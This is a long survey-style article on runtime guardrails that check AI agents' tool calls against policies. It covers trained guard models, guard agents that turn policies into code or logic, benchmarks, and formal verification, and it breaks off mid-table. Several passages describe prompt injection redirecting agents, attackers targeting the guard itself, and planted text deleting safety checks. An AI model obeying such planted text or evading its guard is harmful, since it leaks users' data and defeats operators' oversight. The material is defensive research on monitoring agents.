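# Runtime guardrails that check an AI agent's actions against policy and generate verifiable safety constraints

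## AI agents, their action records and the policies they must follow

A runtime guardrail is a program that sits between an AI agent and the tools the agent uses. Before an action takes effect, the guardrail compares it with a policy, the set of rules the agent must follow, and then allows, blocks or changes it. The check has to come first because agents now book flights, issue refunds, move money and edit files, and many of those actions are hard or impossible to reverse. Policies usually start as prose, so a person or a model has to turn them into constraints, which are single rules that a program can test against the record of what the agent has done. Researchers disagree about who should write the constraints and what should check the record against them.

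### The agent loop and its record

In this field, an agent is a language model that works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with particular arguments. The software runs the function, adds the result to the model's input and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and one user request can lead to hundreds of calls. Since the model only produces text, a guardrail can check each call before the software runs it.

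The trajectory is the ordered record of observations, calls and results that builds up as the loop runs. Designers include different things in it. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) records each tool the agent invoked, its arguments and its result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents. A guardrail cannot enforce a rule about something the record leaves out. For example, it cannot check whether a customer said yes if the record holds only tool calls.

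Most guardrails in production judge one call at a time rather than the whole trajectory, according to *AgentTrust* (2026), so they miss harm that builds up over several steps when each step looks fine alone. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guard models on harmful computer-use tasks whose individual steps look innocent. No model flagged more than 5% of the tasks when given only the first step, and the best model flagged 27% when given every step. The models read task descriptions rather than records of an agent acting, so these figures do not carry over directly to checks on real tool calls. Still, they suggest that access to the history is not enough if the guardrail fails to recognise what the steps add up to.

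Nor can a better judge make up for history it never sees. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, consider two conversations that end in the same booking call. In one the customer has confirmed the booking, in the other not. A guard that sees only the call must give the same verdict both times, so it is wrong once. They also put a number on the loss. Score a guard by the squared difference between its estimate that a call complies and the truth (1 or 0). Hiding the history then adds an average error of

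E[ Var( p(H, A) | A ) ]

where A is the call, H the history, and p the probability of compliance given both. Suppose identical calls comply half the time and the history always settles which. The best guess from the call alone is 0.5, and the added error is 0.25 per call. A guard that reads the history could bring it to zero.

### An assistant that sends email and makes payments

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that acts for one user under three rules. It must never email personal data to a recipient not on an approved list. Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a daily cap. It must send nothing after the user revokes access.

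| Rule | What the check reads | What it remembers | What can decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | The proposed email and the approved list | Nothing | A lookup for the recipient, a judge of meaning for the content |
| Daily cap per recipient | Recipient, amount, a trusted clock | A running total for each recipient and day | A program |
| Nothing sent after revocation | The kind of call | Whether the user has revoked access | A program |

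The personal-data rule is the hardest of the three to enforce, even though it needs only the current call and a list. It depends on a predicate (a yes-or-no statement about an action or state), "contains personal data", and no exact test exists for this predicate. A model or classifier has to read the email, and it may let a violating email through or block a permitted one. Making it stricter lets fewer violating emails through but blocks more permitted ones.

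The payment cap is the reverse case, because checking it requires no judgement but does require information beyond the current call. If the cap is $500, six transfers of $90 to the same person are each under the limit but total $540. The check therefore has to keep a running total and take the date from a clock the agent cannot influence.

Tracking revocation needs even less memory, a single bit that is set once and never cleared. The check is exact only if revoking is a recorded event, such as a click on a settings page. If the user types "please stop mailing people" in the chat, recognising that as a revocation also requires interpreting what the message means.

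### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the assistant sent Dana $250 this morning and now proposes to send her $300 more, with the cap at $500.

The guardrail first intercepts the agent's tool call. Agent toolkits offer ways to do this. For example, Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes hooks, pieces of code that can modify or block a call before it runs. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) added a check to an existing test suite by overriding the one method that every tool call already passed through. The new code checked only calls that write data. Interception does not protect a tool that the agent can reach by another route. Security engineers use the term reference monitor for a program that every action must pass through and that the agent cannot bypass or alter.

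Next, the guardrail finds the constraints that apply. The cap applies, but the personal-data rule doesn't, because it concerns email. The revocation rule applies if "send" covers money as well as messages. The wording is ambiguous, so whoever writes the constraint has to decide. Here we assume that "send" covers both.

The next step is grounding, which means deciding from evidence whether each predicate is true. To do this, the guardrail reads the payment log, the clock and the revocation switch. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an airline example in which a customer wants to cancel a ticket and the check reads stored fields for the fare class, booking time and insurance. If the evidence is missing or the lookup crashes, a fail-closed guardrail blocks the action.

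To evaluate a proposed call, He et al. append it to the trajectory so far and test whether the longer record would break any rule. In Dana's case, the total would be 250 + 300 = 550, which is over the limit of 500.

The guardrail can allow the call, block it or, in Ray's model, substitute a different one, such as a transfer of $250. When a call is blocked, a message usually goes back into the loop. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. In the airline case, the check blocked the cancellation because the ticket was an uninsured basic economy fare outside the 24-hour window. The agent explained the policy and held to it when the customer demanded a supervisor override. Dana's running total stays at $250 because only transfers that go through count towards it.

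### The formal tools behind the checks

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The revocation rule becomes "always, if the user has revoked access, then from that point on never send". Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that 13 were based on temporal logic, more than on any other formal method.

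Rules about agents also have to refer to data, such as which reservation a call concerns. He and colleagues therefore write theirs as logical formulas over the trajectory with a symbol, ≺, for "earlier than". Their rule that an airline agent must check whether a flight has departed before cancelling looks like this, with the names slightly simplified:

∀ c : Cancel . ∃ c′ : CheckNotFlown . c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

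In words, the rule requires that before every call c that cancels a reservation, there is a call c′ that checks the same reservation for flown flights and returns "true, none flown". The condition on the reservation number is easy to forget when writing such a rule. Without it, a check on one customer's booking would allow the agent to cancel another customer's.

An automaton is a machine with a set of states and a rule for moving between them at each event. A guardrail can run one alongside the agent and refuse any call that would lead to a forbidden state. Two ordinary states, "access granted" and "access revoked", cover the revocation rule. For the cap, Ray adds a counter for each recipient on each day.

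A constraint solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or reports that none exist. The best known is Microsoft's Z3. Z3 can check whether the arguments of a proposed call are compatible with a rule, and it can show before deployment that two rules contradict each other.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq check a mathematical proof line by line, so a person or a model can use them to prove that a program behaves correctly on every possible input. Dafny, a related tool, searches for the proof automatically once a programmer has stated what the code should do. Dantas and colleagues rate these tools as giving the highest assurance, but so far only for agents whose work takes the form of code.

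### When people or models write the constraints, and what "verified" means

Teams create most constraints before deployment. They convert the policy once and reuse the result for every task, which leaves time for review. He et al. have a language model draft the rules, and then people check the policy clause by clause to confirm that each enforceable rule has a counterpart in the draft.

A generator can also write constraints at the start of a task. If the user says "pay the electricity bill", a task-specific policy might permit one transfer, to the utility company, and no email. Such a policy is far tighter than a general cap, but because it is new each time, a person is unlikely to read it before it takes effect.

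Constraints written during the task can use what the agent has learned. For example, once the agent opens a bill for $84.20, a constraint can require the transfer to be exactly that amount. But the risk is also higher, because by then the agent has read outside material, which may contain text that an attacker planted to redirect it (prompt injection). The same text could also mislead a model that writes constraints from that page.

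The word "verified" is used in three ways. It can mean that a program checked the rule on one trajectory, as with Dana's $550. This check doesn't show whether later transfers will comply. It can mean that someone proved the checking program correct, for example that its code blocks every transfer over the cap for every sequence of calls. Such a proof holds however the agent behaves, as long as all payments pass through the checker. It can also mean that a prover showed, before the first action, that the plan complies along every branch it might take. He and colleagues do this with Dafny and also run a monitor, because the agent may depart from its plan.

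The trajectory check, the proof of the checker and the proof of the plan all assume that the constraint states the policy correctly. If whoever wrote the constraint misread "daily cap" as a limit on each transfer, all three can succeed while the assistant sends Dana $5,000 in an afternoon.

### Two test suites

Much of the evidence on guardrails comes from two sets of simulated tasks. One deals with attackers and the other with company rules, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

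*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four environments (office workspace, Slack, travel and banking) with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising a calendar. It pairs each task with attacker goals from the same environment and plants the attacker's instructions in the data the agent will read. The launch version had 629 pairs, and version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026). The whole increase is in the workspace suite, which now has 560 pairs, so an average over all pairs mostly reflects results on email, calendar and file tasks.

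AgentDojo reports the share of tasks the agent completes when not under attack. It then pairs user tasks with attacks and reports the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects, and the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues compute these from the environment's final state with ordinary code rather than a language model, because a successful injection might fool the model too. However, *AgentDyn* (2026) puts the average AgentDojo trajectory at three steps, which leaves little room for harm to accumulate.

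*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a policy document, a database and a customer played by another language model. It normally includes no attacker. The domains are airline (50 tasks), retail (115) and telecom (114, sampled from 2,285 that a program generated). In telecom, the simulated customer also has tools and can, for instance, switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. The airline domain suits guardrail research because the booking software does not enforce the airline's cancellation rules, a gap the policy document mentions twice.

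Kang and colleagues sorted the 43 requirements in that airline policy by hand. They found that 14 can be checked from the call's arguments alone, while the other 29 depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup. The count supports their own design, a guard that reads the dialogue, but they list every requirement with its line number, and their most cautious reclassification still leaves 26 in the second group. They also found that the right outcome in 24 of the 50 airline tasks is a refusal. A guardrail that blocked every change could in principle pass nearly half the suite, so an overall score means little without separate scores for tasks that require action and those that require refusal.

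Task success on τ²-bench is an incomplete measure of policy compliance because scoring depends mainly on the end state. *MAD-OPD* (2026) describes the official scorer as checking for an exact match between the final database and a target, although some tasks add other conditions. An agent that cancels an eligible booking without checking eligibility leaves the same database as one that checked, and can earn the same score.

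Sierra, which publishes the suite, reported in 2026 that frontier models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in these domains at the first attempt, so the suite is also getting easy by that measure. Models are less reliable over repeated attempts. In the airline tests by Kang and colleagues, GPT 5.4 without a guardrail succeeded in all four attempts on 46% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 72%.

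### Five views

Proposals for guardrails fall into five broad camps.

| View | Who writes the constraints | When | What checks the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model judges each step | Nobody writes them separately; the model learns from examples or reads the policy | Before deployment | A guard model |
| A guard agent turns policy documents into checks | A language model | Before deployment or during the task | Generated code or logic, often with a model grounding the predicates |
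| A fixed program enforces reviewed rules | People, sometimes from a model's draft | Before deployment | A fixed program |
| A generator writes a new policy for each task | A language model, from the user's request | At the start of the task, sometimes with later updates | Usually a fixed program |
| A prover verifies the whole plan | People or a model write the rules; the agent writes the plan | Rules before deployment, plan before the first action | A prover, often with a monitor behind it |

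Much of the disagreement is over how far to rely on a language model. People who favour a trained judge or a guard agent point to predicates like "contains personal data", which a fixed program cannot evaluate by itself. Defenders of fixed programs answer that a planted sentence can mislead any model that reads it, and that a payment limit should be checked with arithmetic. Those who generate a policy for each task find a general rulebook too loose because it ignores what the user asked for. Those who verify whole plans think checking one action at a time can come too late, because the agent may already have reached a point from which no permitted action completes the task.

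## The case for a trained model that judges each step

The argument for a trained judge starts from harm that depends on meaning and context. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each operation is routine in an office, but together they expose a confidential document. A rule against public links would prevent this, but it would also block every legitimate one. A better rule would have to depend on what the file contains and who should see it. Someone who thought of this case could write such a rule, but defenders of trained judges doubt that anyone can think of enough cases in advance.

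Attempts to list agent risks lend some support to this case. In January 2026 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *AgentDoG* (2026), a guard model built around a catalogue of such risks. By May its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), had added categories because the original list no longer captured the risks newer agents face, such as bypassed approvals or malicious text in a code repository. But a trained model can fall behind too. The laboratory gave the new model extra training on the record formats of two newer agents before testing it on them.

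### Diagnosis and feedback

A developer or an agent needs more than the label "unsafe" to decide what to change, so AgentDoG labels the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that follows. If an agent obeys a planted instruction and emails out a customer list, the source is prompt injection, the failure is unauthorised disclosure and the harm is a loss of privacy. On ATBench, the laboratory's own set of 1,000 trajectories, the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG 1.5 named the right source for 75.2% of unsafe trajectories and the right harm for 62.9%, but the right failure for only 27.5%. Its diagnosis is therefore much more useful for finding where a risk came from than for explaining the agent's mistake. GPT-5.4 named the right failure for 13.5%, though it had no training on these categories.

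*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-Guard, a model that judges each tool call before it runs. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call, then writes a short analysis. It then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to planted text, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. During training, each wrong judgment removed a third of the reward. A companion method, TS-Flow, passes the analysis back to the agent instead of ending the task.

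With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, TS-Flow cut the attack success rate from 56% to 1.2% and raised task success from 27% to 43%. When the same guard model ended the task on detecting an attack, attacks succeeded about as rarely but task success fell to 21%, so the gain in task success came from giving the agent feedback. In another test suite, 7% of attacks succeeded when that feedback was the full analysis, compared with 26% when it was only the safety rating.

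### Estimating the risk of later harm

A check on the next action can come too late. For example, a rule that a car must not collide is little help once the collision is unavoidable. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, instead estimates the probability that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state.

Domain experts choose predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and mark some combinations of them, called states, as unsafe. Software then turns recorded runs into sequences of states and counts how often each state follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

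One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A simplified version, with invented counts, has three states:

- Away: the stove is on and the robot has been out of the kitchen for less than ten minutes.
- Done: the stove is off and the task is over.
- Unsafe: the stove is on and the robot has been out for more than ten minutes.

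Suppose the recorded runs contain 27 steps that start in Away. Of these, 14 stay in Away, 11 lead to Done and 2 lead to Unsafe. ProbGuard adds one to each count, so that a possible but unseen move never gets a probability of zero. The estimates are then 15/30 = 0.5, 12/30 = 0.4 and 3/30 = 0.1. Let p be the probability of ever reaching Unsafe from Away. The robot can get there directly, or it can stay in Away and face the same risk again:

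p = 0.1 + 0.5p, so p = 0.2

The probability of staying safe is 0.8, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would intervene and one with a threshold of 0.7 would not. Looking only one step ahead would have halved the estimated risk.

The chain in the example also assigns the same risk to a robot that has been gone for one minute and one that has been gone for nine, because both are in Away. Real uses share this flaw. Wang and Wei acknowledge that states this coarse can bias the estimates. Their formal bound on the error from limited data does not cover badly chosen states. For household tasks, the bound would also require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs per model, and they used 30.

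In simulated household tasks without a monitor, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely 40.6% of the time and completed 59.4% of tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the agent whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but task success dropped to 10.4%. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt at the same threshold resulted in 14.1% unsafe behaviour and 47.7% task success. ProbGuard therefore offers a choice between caution and usefulness, but people still have to define the unsafe states in advance.

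### A learned summary of the trajectory

DreamGuard replaces the hand-picked states with a learned one. A language model with frozen weights converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. At every step, a small recurrent network uses these lists to update its memory of earlier steps. The memory stays the same size however long the trajectory grows (1,024 numbers plus 32 variables with 32 possible values each), so a check takes only about 25 milliseconds.

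The network uses this memory to predict the state that would follow if the action ran, and computes two scores from the prediction. The immediate-hazard score estimates whether the action would cause harm now, and the prefix-risk score estimates whether the trajectory is heading towards harm. Lin and colleagues first train the network to predict the next observation, then train both scores on labelled trajectories. The target for prefix risk is 1 at the first hazardous action and one step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before and zero earlier than that. The "horizons" are therefore the current action and the next three steps.

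Early signs of trouble are weak, so DreamGuard smooths the prefix-risk score in two ways: a running average in which older scores fade, and a plain average over the last few steps. It then combines the evidence:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂m)(1 − w₃r)

Here h is the immediate-hazard score, m the running average, r the recent average, and the w's are weights. S is high if any of the three is high. The guard blocks the action if h reaches a first threshold, holds it for a cautious response if S reaches a second, and otherwise lets it pass. To set the second threshold, Lin and colleagues take the highest S from each of a set of safe trajectories and choose a value that only a given share of these peaks reach.

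DreamGuard was trained only on SafetyDrift, a set of trajectories in which risk builds up over several steps. On held-out SafetyDrift trajectories, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe cases, an average of 3.6 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. The sample appears to be small, because the detection and false-alarm rates for this suite are all multiples of 1/27, so 96.3% probably means 26 trajectories out of 27.

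DreamGuard performed worse on other benchmarks. On ASSE-Security, which covers data leaks, credential abuse and prompt injection, it intervened in 77.2% of unsafe trajectories, but in only 34.8% before the hazardous action. Early intervention matters less on this benchmark because many of its hazards arrive without a build-up, and stopping the hazardous action itself is soon enough. On AgentDojo, DreamGuard missed 23.1% of unsafe trajectories and interrupted 29.4% of safe ones.

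Reading the history mainly helped the guard avoid flagging harmless actions. When Lin and colleagues removed the recurrent memory, the guard caught every unsafe trajectory in ASSE-Security, but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 73.7%. There is less evidence that the guard detects danger as it builds up. In their published example of gradual risk, S fell to 0.007 one step before the hazardous action and then jumped to 0.921, which looks more like detecting a dangerous action when it appears.

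The online test put several guards in front of a live agent, GPT-5.1, working with simulated tools on 100 cases from ASSE-Security. A language model judged the outcomes.

| Guard | Unsafe cases handled safely (of 48) | Benign tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (18.75%) | 49 (94.23%) |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 15 (31.25%) | 47 (90.38%) |
| TS-Guard | 32 (66.67%) | 47 (90.38%) |
| DreamGuard | 35 (72.92%) | 47 (90.38%) |

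With DreamGuard, 13 unsafe cases (27%) ended badly, down from 39 without a guard, and the agent completed two fewer benign tasks. That failure rate is still far too high for an operator to rely on DreamGuard alone. An attacker with the same odds on each of three independent tries would succeed at least once 61% of the time. DreamGuard's lead over TS-Guard is only three cases.

### Choosing which policy applies

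DreamGuard learns what is hazardous from labels and has no separate input for an organisation's own rules. But an action that is fine in a personal workspace may need approval in a shared one. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the relevant policy before judging. The model reads the trajectory and a one-paragraph summary of each policy's scope from a library. It requests the full text of up to five policies, then writes a rationale and a verdict.

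In one case, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a test database. The agent reads the stored credentials and emails them to an outside address without asking. RePolicy retrieves the policy on external messaging, finds clauses that require the user to authorise both the recipient and the sending of secrets, and labels the trajectory unsafe. A reviewer can look up those clauses, whereas DreamGuard provides only scores.

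Jiang and colleagues used a language model to generate more than 20,000 trajectories for training, and paired them with applicable policies, explanations and safety labels. They call the set PolicyTraj-20K. The model being trained first imitated 5,000 examples, then went through reinforcement learning on another 14,425. The reward weighted correct format at 0.1, retrieving the right policy at 0.3 and reaching the right verdict at 0.6. Each example had its own shuffled and renumbered library of 15 to 35 policies, including some decoys. This kept the model from memorising a policy's position or number, and pushed it to match the trajectory to the policy's scope.

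Jiang and colleagues tested RePolicy on 7,369 trajectories from six benchmarks. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of unsafe trajectories caught with the share of alarms that were correct. RePolicy averaged 88.2, against 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79.7 for the original AgentDoG. One benchmark, AgentHazard, contains no safe trajectories, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on it. Without AgentHazard, RePolicy still leads with 85.9, against 82.3 for GPT-5.4, the next best of these models. However, the general-purpose models did not have the policy library. DynaGuard, which is the same size as RePolicy and did have the library, averaged 76.5.

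Most of the improvement came from imitation, which raised the average from 58.5 to 87.0. Reinforcement learning added 1.2 points overall but lowered the score on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of agents using real tools, from 72.2 to 62.8. It also raised the rate of retrieving the right policy from 94.4% to 98.5%. Some of that gain may have come from retrieving more policies, since the average number retrieved rose from 1.9 to 3.2 and the reward did not penalise extra ones.

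These tests used complete recorded trajectories, so they do not show whether RePolicy can stop an action in time. Scores are also not comparable between papers. GPT-5.4 scores 96.8 on ATBench in RePolicy's comparison but 76.7 in AgentDoG 1.5's.

### Missing proof and planted text

Critics object that a learned model's verdict comes without proof. RePolicy's citations make its verdicts easier to review, but its training never checked whether the rationale follows from the policy. DreamGuard's calibration doesn't provide a proof either. In its online test, Lin and colleagues set the target for false alarms at 60% of safe trajectories, yet the guard prevented only two of 52 benign tasks from being completed. The mismatch was harmless there, but it shows that a calibrated rate may be a poor guide to what happens in a different setting.

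Critics also object that the judge reads text an attacker may have written. Mou and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a guard on steps from AgentDojo. It flagged every unsafe call, but their figures imply that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. Planted text anywhere in the history was often enough to trigger a flag. TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls and flagged about 7% of the safe ones, so training helps a great deal. But the planted text in AgentDojo targets the agent, and an attacker who knows about the guard can target the guard too. Ray shows that calibration on ordinary data does not carry over once an attacker can shape what the judge reads.

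Defenders of a trained judge reply that a system without one must still answer the same questions. In Ray's analysis, a fixed program can enforce a rule exactly only if it receives correct answers about the rule's predicates. Some predicates, like "contains personal data", need interpretation. In the database case, whether "help them get set up" authorises sending credentials to an outside contractor depends on what the user meant.

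This reply seems right for rules about meaning, but it gives no reason to use a judge to enforce a payment cap. A designer can also restrict the model to one narrow question inside a formal policy, which limits what a misled judge can permit. Jiang and colleagues themselves advise against relying on RePolicy alone in high-stakes settings, and recommend combining it with access control, logging and human oversight.

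## The case for a guard agent that turns policy documents into checks

A guard agent is a language-model agent that reads a policy, works out what to check, and runs those checks on another agent's actions. People who favour this design accept that some rules need interpretation, but prefer to ask a model several narrow questions rather than one broad one. "Does this query read the diagnosis table?" is easier to answer and audit than "Is this action safe?" Code or logic can then combine the answers into a verdict. When the policy changes, the operator supplies the new text instead of retraining a judge model.

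Putting the policy in the first agent's own prompt instead protects poorly. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test set covering ten families of policies. Every violation uses a tool the agent is allowed to use, so a list of banned tools would catch none of them. Their separate guard cut attack success by 40–44% compared with the policy in the prompt alone, and it rejected fewer benign requests. Because they trained the guard on examples, the result supports having a separate guard but is weak evidence on whether that guard should write its own checks.

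### Writing code for each check

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such guard and was published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The operator gives GuardAgent a safety request in ordinary language, a description of the agent it will guard, and a log of that agent's inputs and actions. A language model then writes a plan that identifies the key terms in the request, the part that applies to this user, and the part that applies to the agent's proposed action, and specifies how code should compare the two parts.

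The model then turns the plan into Python. It may call only functions from a toolbox that the operator can extend, because otherwise it tends to invent functions that don't exist. GuardAgent supplies worked examples from a memory of similar cases for both the plan and the code. It then runs the code and denies the action if the code reports a violation.

In one hospital example, an administrator asks an agent for a patient's lab results, and the agent's query reads the "lab" database. The safety request lists the databases open to each role, and "lab" is not on the administrators' list. The generated code looks up the user's role, checks the queried database against that role's list and returns a denial that names the database.

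Code helps here because it applies the rules without exceptions. In another case, a nurse asked a question that needed both the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses may not read the diagnosis database. A model that judged the case directly added "diagnosis" to the list of databases nurses may read, apparently because the question called for it, and granted access. GuardAgent's code compared the query with the original list.

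Xiang and colleagues built two test sets that later work has reused. EICU-AC has 316 questions about intensive-care patients, each from a physician, a nurse or an administrator. Mind2Web-SC has 200 web tasks and six rules, such as one against renting a car without a driving licence. Running on GPT-4, GuardAgent gave the right verdict on 98.7% of the hospital questions and 90.0% of the web tasks. It allowed every permitted web task but caught only 80 of the 100 violations.

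It was weakest on a rule that limited searches for films, music and videos to users in certain countries. The model often failed to recognize that the rule applied to a detailed request. Code cannot fix this kind of error, because a program doesn't check a rule that its author didn't think to include.

The same GPT-4 without the code step got 97.5% and 82.5%, so writing code improved the verdicts only modestly, but it improved the reasons given for them much more. On the hospital questions, GuardAgent named exactly the right forbidden databases in 97.5% of violations, compared with 67.9% for the model alone. An agent needs that information to correct its query, and an auditor needs it to review the denial.

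Putting the rules into the hospital agent's own prompt worked far worse. With GPT-4, the agent correctly answered only 3.2% of the questions it was allowed to answer. Xiang and colleagues report that GuardAgent never harmed permitted tasks, whichever model it ran on. Their other figures support this for GPT-4, but the precision and recall they report for Llama 3.1 imply that the guard denied about 14 of the 100 permitted web tasks.

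### Checks that change with use

GuardAgent depends on an operator who knows the risks and can write them down. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is designed to also find risks nobody has listed. It starts from three general aims (keeping information confidential, accurate and available) and writes specific checks for each action. The operator can also add rules.

AGrail uses two copies of one language model. The first, the Analyzer, looks up the checks that AGrail used for similar actions and can revise them, merge duplicates or add new ones. The second, the Executor, handles each check by calling a tool, answering by reasoning, or deleting the check as redundant, wrong or too strict. AGrail blocks the action if any check fails, and it saves the checks that the Executor did not delete to memory. To find similar actions, AGrail first rewrites each one in general terms, so that a check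 it learned from moving one file also applies to moving another.

Such a guard needs tools because a command doesn't always reveal its risks. Moving a file, for example, is harmless unless the destination already has a file with the same name, which the move may overwrite. AGrail writes a check for this and calls a tool to look at the destination.

Luo and colleagues tested AGrail on Safe-OS, a set of 100 cases they built around an agent working in a Linux system. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the guard's model, AGrail stopped every prompt injection and all but 5% of the attacks that depend on the state of the file system, while letting through 95.6% of normal actions. With a plain safety prompt instead of explicit checks, the same model let through only half of the normal actions and missed more attacks of both kinds.

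AGrail did less well against hidden web page elements that make an agent leak a user's data. In one version of the attack, 28% of attempts got past it, the same rate as with the plain prompt.

The memory improved accuracy on held-out tasks from Mind2Web-SC. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy rose from 95.6% without memory to 99.1% with a memory that kept updating. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 67.9% to 84.1%. But GPT-4o-mini's results also depended on the order in which the cases arrived, and its accuracy varied by about eight points either side of 73%.

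A memory can also preserve mistakes. The Executor may delete any check that it classifies as blocking legitimate work. If planted text caused it to delete a necessary check, later actions could run without that check. An operator who relies on such a memory would want a record of deletions and a way to reverse them.

### From a policy handbook to logical rules

AGrail's checks are sentences, and a model decides whether each one holds. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) turns the policy into logic before the agent starts work. It begins with long documents such as the EU AI Act or the staff handbook of the software company GitLab.

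GPT-4o first copies out each policy that restricts behaviour, along with its definitions, its scope and its place in the document. The instructions forbid summarising, so a reviewer can trace every later rule back to the original wording. GPT-4o then translates each policy into rules in temporal logic, built from predicates. GitLab's handbook, for example, forbids users to delete confidential information without authorisation. The rule becomes:

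(confidential data AND NOT authorised user) IMPLIES NOT delete data

"Delete data" is an action predicate, and the other two are state predicates, which describe the situation. ShieldAgent also keeps "physical rules", which relate facts about the situation to one another, such as the rule that private data belongs to the class GitLab calls "red". The logic can also express order in time, but the paper's example GitLab rules contain no "always" or "until". Those rules describe a single moment, so anything about earlier steps has to enter through a predicate such as "authorised user".

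Translation can go wrong in ways that are hard to spot. The instructions that Chen and colleagues give GPT-4o contain an example. To show how to express "only authorized users can access personal data", they offer this formula:

(authorised AND has legitimate need) IMPLIES access personal data

The implication is reversed and should be "access personal data IMPLIES (authorised AND has legitimate need)". An "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the rule as written lets an unauthorised user open the data and is broken when an authorised user with a legitimate need leaves the data alone. The GitLab deletion rule above has the right form, so GPT-4o did not always copy the mistake.

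### Refining the rules and grouping them by action

A first translation usually contains vague, compound and duplicate rules, and ShieldAgent improves it in two alternating stages. In the first stage, GPT-4o corrects formulas that don't match the policy, splits compound rules into simple ones, and replaces predicates that nobody could observe. When the budget is limited, it starts with the vaguest rules. To estimate vagueness, software converts each predicate's description into a list of numbers and averages its similarity to the closest other descriptions. A predicate that resembles many others is probably too general, and each rule gets the score of its vaguest predicate.

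Fixing rules one at a time can create new duplicates or contradictions, so in the second stage the software groups similar predicates from the whole set, and GPT-4o merges those that mean the same thing. The two stages repeat until nothing changes or the budget runs out. Chen and colleagues say human experts may then review the result, but the method does not require it.

In the last step before deployment, ShieldAgent groups the rules by action. It links two state predicates if they occur in the same rule or have similar meanings, and sorts the linked predicates into clusters. For each action, it then combines every cluster that contains a rule about that action into a rule circuit, the set of rules to consult when the agent attempts that action. For example, an attempt to delete data triggers the deletion circuit, which excludes rules that concern only purchases.

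### Grounding the predicates for one action

Suppose an agent on GitLab is about to delete an old dataset. ShieldAgent identifies the action, retrieves the deletion circuit, and has to find out whether the data is confidential and whether the user has authorised the deletion. It looks in its memory for similar checks that went well and uses them as examples for a new plan. The plan can use four operations:

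| Operation | What it does | Use in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Lists relevant items from the agent's history | Finds the user's messages about the dataset |
| Binary check | Answers a yes-or-no question | Decides whether a message authorises deletion |
| Detect | Calls content-moderation services | Looks for sensitive material in the dataset |
| Formal verify | Runs code that tests a rule against the truth values | Tests the deletion rule |

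Once every predicate has a value, the formal step is easy. If the data is confidential, the user has not authorised the deletion, and the agent is about to delete the data, the action breaks the rule. Two small fine-tuned models make the harder judgements earlier, when they carry out the searches and yes-or-no checks. If one of them treats "can you tidy up the old project?" as permission to delete, the formal step will find that the action complies, because its logic is valid but its premise is false.

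### How a broken rule can fail to block an action

ShieldAgent gives each rule a weight instead of blocking every action that breaks one. Chen and colleagues point out that some extracted rules are wrong and others matter less, so a guard that treated them all as absolute would block too much. ShieldAgent uses these weights in a Markov logic network, a model that assigns a higher probability to a situation when the rules it satisfies carry more weight.

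Once the state predicates have values, only two situations remain: the action runs or it doesn't. Let A be the total weight of the rules that hold if the action runs, and B the total weight of those that hold if it does not. Then:

P(action) = eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

P(no action) = eᴮ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

ShieldAgent allows the action if P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε, where the operator chooses the threshold ε.

Two rules about deletion, with invented weights, show what this permits. The first, with weight 2.0, forbids deleting confidential data without authorisation. The second, with weight 0.5, requires notifying the project's members beforehand. Both apply only if the agent deletes something, so both hold automatically if it does nothing, and B is always 2.5.

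| What the deletion breaks | A | P(action) | P(no action) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
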